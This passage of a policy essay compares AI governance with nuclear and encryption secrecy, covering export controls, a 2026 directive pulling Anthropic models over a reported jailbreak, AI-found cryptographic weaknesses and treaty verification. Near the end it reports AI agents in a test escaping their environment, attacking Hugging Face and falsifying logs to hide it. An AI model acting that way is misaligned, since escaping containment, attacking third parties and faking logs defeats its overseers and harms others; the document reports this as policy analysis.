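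In December 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) covered both public cryptography and atomic Restricted Data in one report. But Congress never made cryptography "born secret", or classified from the moment of its creation, as atomic data is. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials proposed that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them.

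One person who refused to cooperate could defeat such a system. In 1989 Xerox agreed to hold back a paper on encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it on the internet. Researchers abroad had no obligation to the NSA. Even complete secrecy could not stop others from finding the same mathematics. British government cryptographers worked out the equivalent of RSA in 1973 and kept it secret, but researchers in the United States published it four years later.

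At least one important discovery in cryptography stayed secret for about 16 years. Around 1974, IBM engineers designing a cipher for civilian use discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, they did not publish it, and it became public only when two Israeli researchers published it in 1990. A few employees of one company kept this secret while working closely with the government, but the NSA never managed to stop a whole academic field from publishing.

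### High fences around narrow areas

Officials in the early 1980s also worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. In 1982, a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that universities accounted for only a small part of the Soviet gains, most of which came from espionage and buying equipment. The panel warned that security through secrecy would eventually weaken American security by weakening American technology.

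The Corson panel did not reject all controls. It accepted classification for some work and recommended that the government restrict other university research only if it met four conditions. They give a useful test for AI training methods:

| Condition set in 1982 | AI training methods in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The field moves quickly from basic science to application | Yes |
| It has direct military uses, or is dual-use and concerns production techniques | Yes |
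| Sharing it would soon give the rival a significant military benefit | Plausible for some methods, such as those that improve hacking |
| The United States is the only source, or the other sources guard it equally well | No |

AI does not meet the last condition because Chinese companies publish many of their own methods. An American secrecy rule would hold back American papers, but everyone could still read the Chinese ones.

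President Reagan adopted much of the panel's advice in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and officials should classify work when national security requires controlling it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001. But the directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, which excludes companies' proprietary research. Much of the leading AI research now happens inside companies that don't publish it, so the directive protects a smaller share of AI research than it did of university cryptography.

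### Encryption as a munition

American export law was stricter about software than about papers. Until 1996 it classed most encryption programs as munitions, and companies could easily export only weak versions. A common limit was a key of 40 bits, or binary digits:

Possible keys = 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

A computer can break encryption by trying every possible key. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to break a message encrypted with the export version of the Netscape browser, which had 40-bit keys. It took eight days. The American version had 128-bit keys, and since each extra bit doubles the work, the same search would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. The NSA presumably wanted foreign messages to stay readable, but cheaper computers made them readable to criminals too. In 2015, long after the policy ended, researchers found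 that attackers could still trick many websites into using export-grade keys.

People found ways around export controls on strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Printed books did not need an export licence, so his supporters published the program's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild it.

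Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code of an encryption method he had invented. He argued that code was speech and that the licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, the kind of restriction that had blocked *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb. A federal judge agreed with him, and so did two of three appeal judges in 1999. The two appeal judges objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and gave applicants no firm deadline or proper court review. They limited their ruling to source code, the form of a program that people write and read.

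The appeals court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could hear the case. Before that panel heard it, the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 to let people post most encryption source code online after notifying officials. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final decision on the old rules. The *Progressive* case had also left the law unsettled, because the government dropped its case.

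The export rules slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, which was part of what the NSA wanted. They failed to keep it from anyone determined to have it, because foreign programmers could write it as well as Americans could. American companies complained of losing sales to foreign competitors, and their lobbying probably did as much as the lawsuits to end the policy.

### From staged release to silence

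AI researchers used to publish almost everything. Google described the transformer in an open paper in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in stages and watched for misuse. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI published the original in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

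The gradual release of GPT-2, a model that now looks harmless, tested an approach companies still use, releasing a model in stages and learning from the early users. It also showed that competent outsiders with a modest budget could reproduce the model from a description of the method. Training a leading model costs far more today, so fewer people can repeat the work, and companies have stopped describing how they do it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers by six months to protect its competitive position.

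Commercial secrecy has often failed to keep broad methods from able competitors. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid both the training method and the model's full reasoning. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method that produced similar results, along with the weights of its R1 model. Whether or not DeepSeek learned something from o1's answers, knowing that such a model was possible must have helped, just as knowing that a bomb was possible helped the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment.

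AI may also make secrets easier to rediscover, since a competitor's own models may be able to work out a method that it would once have had to steal. Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, argued in a talk released in November 2026 that confidentiality will protect less than it used to, according to ITmedia's *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない*.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, wants to stop some AI research altogether. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI wants the research ban because algorithmic progress would otherwise make the limit on training runs less effective.

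Nuclear history has no close parallel to such a ban. The Atomic Energy Act moved sensitive research into secret laboratories, where it continued, and the NPT lets physicists in every member state study fission. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because officials would have to judge what a piece of research might lead to. MIRI can reply that promising ideas still need large experiments, which inspectors could look for if governments kept track of chips. Its researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

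### A licence for model weights

The US government first tried to control model weights with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exemptions for many companies based in the United States or allied countries. It did not cover open-weight models. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because officials saw little point in restricting these models if foreigners could download a better one.

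The Trump administration dropped the rule in May of that year, two days before companies had to comply, so its repeal is little evidence of whether it could have worked. But the rule exempted closed models weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so it would have covered fewer closed models whenever someone released a stronger open-weight one.

Licensing also does not stop people who steal a model's weights. In 2024, researchers at RAND counted 38 ways to do this, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware. They thought companies would need years of work and help from intelligence agencies to withstand the most capable states. Nuclear laboratories could screen their staff and disconnect their computers from outside networks, but an AI company has to keep its weights on machines that serve millions of customers over the internet.

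### Eighteen days in June

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can decide who uses the model and change that decision later. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In June, the government had tried to use export law to decide who could use a company's model.

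Anthropic had two new models that month. It tightly restricted the stronger one, Mythos 5, because of its hacking abilities. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that Fable 5, a limited version with more safeguards, had gone on general sale that week. On 2 June President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government vetting before release.

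An Amazon researcher found what appeared to be a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, who feared that criminals could use it for cyberattacks. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees.

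Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

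The letter stayed secret, which made the government's case hard to judge. According to Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, one security researcher who had seen the work called it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak". Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

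On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, including operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

### What crosses the border

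The government relied on two powers, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department notify a company in writing that it needs a licence for exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

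Both powers apply to exports, and Anthropic had not sent its weights anywhere. A foreign customer sends a request to a data centre, where a computer runs the model and returns an answer. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if the foreigners received no code or technology. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power. The November 2026 rule on rented chips avoids part of this difficulty because it requires a licence for the chips themselves.

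Officials could answer that export law has always covered more than objects. If an American engineer explains a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California, the law treats the conversation as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country. Nuclear law goes further and requires permission for many kinds of help to foreign nuclear programmes, including advice. A model that writes a working cyberattack on request gives its user something closer to expert help than to ordinary software.

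The comparison fits particular answers from the model better than the model as a whole. Deemed-export rules cover specified information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item, and the letter identified no such item. Most of Fable's foreign users were not asking about anything sensitive. The military-intelligence rule is also a weak basis for a worldwide ban, because it applies to certain countries, while the letter covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons.

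A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls within weeks, so the courts may never decide what counts as an export of AI, just as they never finally decided Bernstein's case.

Hoefer also asks whether the government should control any model that has a dangerous ability, or only one that adds to what an adversary can already obtain. Anthropic's defence depended on the second test. The first is easier to apply, because officials do not need to know what every other model can do. It also lets them act before an ability has spread too far to contain, but nearly every advanced model has some ability that someone could call dangerous. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government could tell which test it had used in June.

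Officials took an AI capability back from its users within hours, which nuclear secrecy could never do. Once *The Progressive* had explained how a hydrogen bomb works, no one could take that knowledge back from its readers. But officials can withdraw access only to models that stay on their developer's servers.

### Is a model speech?

Opponents of AI controls often argue, as Ben Horowitz did in his dispute with the White House, that restricting models means outlawing mathematics. The objection is strong for research papers, because a law requiring AI researchers to get a licence before publishing would be a prior restraint, and the government would have to defend it without the long tradition of secrecy that surrounds nuclear weapons.

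The free-speech argument is harder to make for model weights. The judges who sided with Bernstein stressed that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but no one can read billions of numbers that way. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but accepted that national security could still outweigh that protection because code also makes computers do things. A court might see published weights as closer to a machine than to an essay. The developer could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that publishing them is part of a scientific report.

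The free-speech claim seems weakest for access to a running model, because Anthropic could still publish anything it liked about Fable and Mythos. But the appeal judges' procedural objection in Bernstein's case also applies to the June directive. A secret letter with no stated standard lets officials punish a company they dislike, and the government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to drop limits on military use.

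### The findings of December 2026

For most of 2026, Anthropic published the weaknesses that its models found in encryption. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

In November the company showed draft papers on lattices to outside cryptographers and the government. Lattices are the mathematics behind two new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if anyone built a large enough one. The new attack needed such a computer and was slower than known methods for keys of realistic size, but rumours still spread that AI had broken the internet's security.

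The secret came out after Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title, a kind of fingerprint that would later prove he had known it. Although a title cannot be calculated from its hash, anyone can check whether a guess matches. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. Anthropic published the papers that evening, 30 November. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, could not see why Anthropic had not published them when the rumours began, since the result posed no immediate danger. Elliot Glazer, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, blamed the secrecy for needless panic.

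*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, under which only small teams in close contact with the NSA would continue the work. It is unclear whether every company complied.

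On 2 December American security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant standards. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind the encryption. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

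Szilárd asked physicists for much the same restraint in 1939, when several groups had also made the discovery independently. He failed because Joliot would not agree, whereas the two American companies did agree, at least about these findings. The companies' researchers are more like IBM's engineers in the 1970s than the physicists of 1939, since few people know the secret and their employers control what they publish. The findings also come closer than ordinary AI research to meeting the Corson panel's last condition, because the United States may for now be the only source. Outsiders cannot be sure of that, and the companies themselves noted that other countries have capable laboratories.

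The companies are at a disadvantage because the December announcements were public. Georgy Flerov had to infer from the silence of American journals that something important was going on, but a rival can now read that the weaknesses exist and that the post-quantum standards do not share them. Google and Mozilla may have given outsiders a further hint about where to look when they announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used type of encryption. The government could hardly have avoided disclosing the weaknesses, since defenders will not replace their systems without a reason.

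Sources disagree about how quickly a rival could exploit the secret. The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won't Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* says there is about zero gap between knowing a mathematical breakthrough and using it. In VandeHei's less alarming account, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. If so, the need for compute still limits who can use the idea, as the need for plutonium did with nuclear weapons, though many more countries have compute.

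Cryptographers object to secrecy because people trust a cipher only after many experts have publicly tried to break it. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner whose company sells encryption products, accepts that researchers should delay disclosing a dangerous weakness while others repair the damage. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries would carry on (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). A group of more than 20 cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers asked AI companies to share even their failed attacks, so that others could see which systems had held up and how intensively the models had attacked them.

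In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) defends telling a few experts first, and would have liked everyone to wait for the announcement. Security researchers have long handled software flaws this way, often giving the maker about 90 days before they publish. Unlike nuclear secrecy, such a delay has a natural end, because an attack on a cipher loses most of its value once people stop using that cipher.

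Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027. Many banks, hospitals and government offices will probably take longer, and by then other companies' models may be able to find the same weaknesses. New encryption also won't protect messages that a foreign intelligence service has already recorded.

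## Inspection and agreement between states

A government can keep secrets and restrict exports on its own, but to stop a rival from building something dangerous, it usually needs the rival's agreement. Each side then needs a way to check what the other is doing. The United States first sought such an agreement in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, a committee led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Any national enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would not have to guess at a country's intentions.

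In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations. He added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

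Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure on Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom she also reviews, stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. It had some reason to, because it would have had to open its territory to foreigners and abandon its own project while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States handed them over, its scientists would have known how to build more. A fairer plan might have failed too, since Stalin had greatly expanded his bomb project after Hiroshima. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals are unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

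### Why the NPT succeeded

By 1968, when the NPT opened for signature, the two superpowers could destroy each other, and neither wanted more nuclear states. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only under those conditions. The treaty also restricted the superpowers far less than the Baruch Plan would have, because they kept their weapons and most of the restrictions applied to other states.

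Many of those other countries wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb. Some also feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for IAEA inspection, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). France and China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

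### Why only nine states have the bomb

The September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, in Minval's translation, explains much of the record by causes other than the treaty:

| Countries | What happened | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Taiwan | Gave up early programmes | American pressure, combined with security guarantees and access to markets |
| Libya | Gave up its programme | Long American and British pressure |
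| Sweden, Switzerland | Gave up their plans | Cost |
| Argentina, Brazil | Gave up their programmes | New democratic governments preferred regional co-operation |
| South Africa | Built six warheads and dismantled them | Priorities changed as apartheid ended |
| India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Built the bomb | They were determined and could withstand pressure |

These explanations overlap. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 under American pressure, so the pressure worked partly through the treaty. Inspections can also make pressure more effective, because other governments are more likely to believe the IAEA than a foreign intelligence agency. The treaty could hardly restrain India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined it.

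The essay also credits Israeli air strikes with destroying the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. This overstates what the strike on Iraq achieved. After Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad in 1981, Iraq turned to secret enrichment and was close to a weapon when the Gulf War began in 1991.

Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None acquired a bomb as a member, though North Korea did after leaving. Institutions therefore seem to have helped most where a government was undecided, or where a powerful country was willing to act on what inspectors found. Kennedy's figure of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states was also a warning, so the gap between it and the actual nine does not measure what any policy achieved.

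### What happens after inspectors find a violation

The IAEA cannot stop a state from building a bomb. If it cannot verify that a country is complying, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The NPT specifies no penalties. The agency itself can cut off technical help, ask for equipment back and suspend a state's membership rights, but these measures would do little to deter a government determined to build a bomb.

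In 1992, IAEA inspectors found on their first visits to North Korea that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

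The IAEA missed the violation in Syria. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, but the agency did not conclude until 2011 that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor. Syria was by then sliding into civil war, and the Security Council took no action.

Iran's case is more mixed. The Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. After the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment. Inspectors, acting partly on tips from governments, took samples at three undeclared sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. In 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional protocol, the stricter safeguards agreement that had given inspectors access. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, and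 Israel began bombing Iran the next day.

Weak penalties also make inspection harder, because a government that has little to fear from getting caught will take bigger risks. If a cheat who is caught gains nothing and pays a penalty, cheating stops being worthwhile at this point:

Chance of detection needed = gain from cheating ÷ (gain from cheating + penalty)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, inspectors need to catch half of all cheats to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they need to catch 90 per cent. A government that expects superintelligence to give its first owner a lasting advantage might consider the gain far larger than that.

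### What AI agreements would inspect

Proposals for AI differ in how much inspection they require and in what they offer governments in return:

| Proposal | What someone would check | What states would gain |
|---|---|---|
| An IAEA for AI | The largest AI projects, through audits, safety tests and records of compute | Common standards and some assurance about rivals |
| Chips for Peace | Members' rules for AI developers, and where advanced chips go | A share of AI's benefits and continued access to chips |
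| An NPT-like bargain over chips | Whether a state regulates AI well enough to own powerful chips | Chips for those that qualify, and fewer dangerous projects elsewhere |
| A ban on superintelligence | Chips, data centres and the size of training runs | Protection from a rival's superintelligence, or from losing control of their own |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Nothing by consent, since intelligence agencies would watch rivals' projects | A way to stop a rival from achieving dominance |

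Most of the publications in Hatz's review that discuss the IAEA as a model also stress its limits. Some predict several overlapping bodies instead, perhaps with one setting standards and another assessing the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming.

Cullen O'Keefe based Chips for Peace (2024) on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Under his plan, member states would regulate their most advanced AI developers, share the benefits widely and together deny essential inputs to countries that stayed out. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed the bargain over chips. A related plan by Emery-Xu and colleagues, "NPT+", would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, subject to norms on its use and a duty to share the benefits. They designed it partly to avoid very intrusive inspections, but acknowledge that clubs of advanced countries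 can deepen global inequality, a complaint many states have long made about the NPT.

A safe reward is hard to find for any of these bargains. A country that receives low-enriched fuel still needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant to make a bomb, but a country that receives advanced chips can use them directly for a dangerous training run. Suppliers could instead offer access to models or rented computing power, which they can withdraw. Recipients would then depend on the suppliers, much as buyers of nuclear fuel do.

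A ban offers no technology in exchange, so it appeals only to governments that already fear superintelligence. MIRI's draft agreement, which would also restrict research, is one version. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "pause button" for large training runs, with a worldwide register of chips, identity checks on buyers and limits built into the hardware. They cite 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible ceiling for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second as a possible limit for a cluster of chips. A cluster at that limit would contain about 100,000 H100s. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of their top speed:

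Time to reach the ceiling = 10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days

A cluster a tenth as large would take a month, so inspectors would have to watch many sites well below the limit.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which would not depend on states' consent. Rivals would sabotage a state's bid for dominance by hacking the project's data centres or, in the extreme case, bombing them. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack, which is hard to mistake. Under this proposal, they would threaten to strike first and would have to judge from outside when a research project had gone too far. Israel's raid on the Syrian reactor is a closer precedent, although China or the United States could hit back much harder than Syria.

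Baum and colleagues, also covered in Hatz's review, draw nearly the opposite lesson from deterrence, and a government would find it hard to follow both. They suggest that states should threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist fairly peacefully.

### Could inspectors check AI?

Baker thinks states could verify compliance with agreements on AI, at least for training runs that need very large numbers of specialised chips. He based the argument on three kinds of nuclear agreement, and did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team.

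Besides the NPT, he examined arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. The earliest relied on satellites because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) and its successors allowed inspections, with quotas of 10 to 28 visits a year. Inspectors mostly counted missiles and measured their length. Under the 2010 New START treaty, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. He also studied the nuclear test bans, which rely on sensors around the world. The main network detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

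The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, but few governments have seriously tested them. No state is known to have tried to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while under an additional protocol. For the three arms treaties with extensive inspections, Baker found one allegation of serious secret cheating. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned, and later withdrew from the treaty.

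For AI, he suggests chips that record their own activity in a way that reveals tampering. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said and that nobody had altered them. The records would then show whether a training run had broken the rules.

He argues that secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent, which would worry governments and companies, were all manageable problems in the nuclear case. States would have to disclose the locations of their data centres, as the superpowers did with their nuclear missile bases. He roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspections would be no more than states accept for nuclear safeguards. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, enough to buy around 5,000 H100s at $30,000 each. He expects governments to tolerate less expense and disruption for AI than for nuclear weapons unless they come to see AI as a more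 pressing danger.

His optimism depends on two kinds of preparation. Engineers must develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's code and data, and the on-chip counters this would require still have no working prototype. Governments must also set up a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly when they have the political will. The IAEA grew this way, starting with research reactors in the 1960s and later covering every nuclear site a country declared.

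*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats the missing technology as less of a problem, because frequent visits to data centres could often replace it. Governments would still prefer the technology, since visits would bring foreign inspectors close to a company's most valuable secrets.

A follow-up by Baker and his co-authors, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), divides the inspectors' work into checking declared computing and searching for undeclared computing. For declared work, inspectors would have to confirm that a model came from the training its developer described and that its test results were genuine. To find undeclared computing, they would have to account for all the computing done in known data centres and look for hidden ones. The proposal combines devices inside and outside the chips with whistle-blower programmes, interviews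 with staff and national intelligence, so that if one method failed, others might still detect a violation.

Finding hidden sites has been the weakest part of nuclear safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the IAEA failed to notice under its original agreements. Diplomats drafted those agreements around 1970 on the assumption that most countries could not build a complete fuel cycle alone, and that intelligence agencies would find and report secret sites. The IAEA still relies heavily on tips from those agencies.

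### Software, companies and speed

Critics of an IAEA for AI object that inspectors cannot see what software is for. Baker's plan partly avoids this problem by examining chips, but chip inspections cannot cover models that people have already copied or training that needs little compute. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, wants engineers to make permitted AI systems easier to tell from forbidden ones, and cites the INF Treaty. That treaty banned land-based missiles of certain ranges whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, so inspectors did not have to determine which kind was on board. An AI treaty could similarly ban a broad class of training runs, but that would also stop many harmless projects.

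Private firms run many nuclear power stations, and governments require them to keep accounts and admit inspectors. Governments could require the same of AI companies, so companies leading AI development is less of an obstacle than it seems. However, officials might have trouble judging whether a company had told them everything, since its staff usually understand the models much better.

The slow pace of changing inspection rules is a harder problem. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 and the IAEA's adoption of the model additional protocol, and each state then had to ratify its own protocol. In 2021, 132 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, and the agency was still assessing whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear material or activities. If AI methods became three times as efficient each year, the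 compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 729 (3⁶) in the six years it took to adopt the model protocol.

Baker's history suggests a partial remedy. The IAEA could introduce some new inspection techniques by majority vote, and these spread much faster than changes that national parliaments had to approve. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly propose letting experts lower the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier ones. Governments would have to agree to follow rules before knowing their details.

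### Does agreement need a shared shock?

The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, an event that turns fear into political action. It cites recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had escaped from test environments and reached the internet without permission. These incidents alarmed Washington, but they did no large-scale harm and were remote from most people's lives, so according to the essay they are unlikely to produce lasting pressure for oversight.

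In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, in a closed computing environment. Gibbons says the designers thought the agents' task was impossible. The agents created an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided into teams. They then exploited a weakness to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get information they needed. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents broke into the platform and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

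The bombing of Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people in a day and left no doubt about what the new weapon could do. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and observers can reasonably disagree about whether it shows agents escaping human control or a badly secured test. But unlike Hiroshima, where American airmen dropped the bomb on orders, the incident showed that agents could attack another company without anyone at OpenAI telling them to.

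Hiroshima did not lead to agreement. Governments took the Baruch Plan seriously because of the bombing, but the plan failed within 17 months, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than two decades later. The bombing also persuaded Stalin to speed up the Soviet bomb program, which suggests that a disaster can make rivals want a technology more if it demonstrates the technology's power as well as its danger.

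Less deadly crises produced more practical results. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, and within a year they had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. India's 1974 nuclear explosion led exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Governments strengthened safeguards after the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991. Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, compared the discovery's effect on safeguards with Chernobyl's effect on reactor safety. In these cases governments broadly agreed on what had gone wrong, and in Iraq's case they also had an existing inspectorate to strengthen. This supports building a modest inspection system for AI before an emergency.

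Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, uses game theory to explain why neither the United States nor China slows its AI development. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides would be better off if they co-operated, but whatever one side does, the other does better by cheating. Inspection helps because each side can see whether the other has cheated and respond. Kluth thinks AI may be closer to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and crash if neither swerves. A driver who is certain that the other will not swerve should swerve. A government would therefore slow down by itself only if it was convinced that the race would end in disaster, and a shock could convince it of that.

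### Washington and Shenzhen, autumn 2026

During President Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the US and China agreed to hold talks on AI in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt the term itself.

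Trump said the United States was leading in AI by at least a year and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This is far from the mutual vulnerability that made the NPT possible. At the same summit, both governments said Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, which showed that the older nuclear bargain still has some force.

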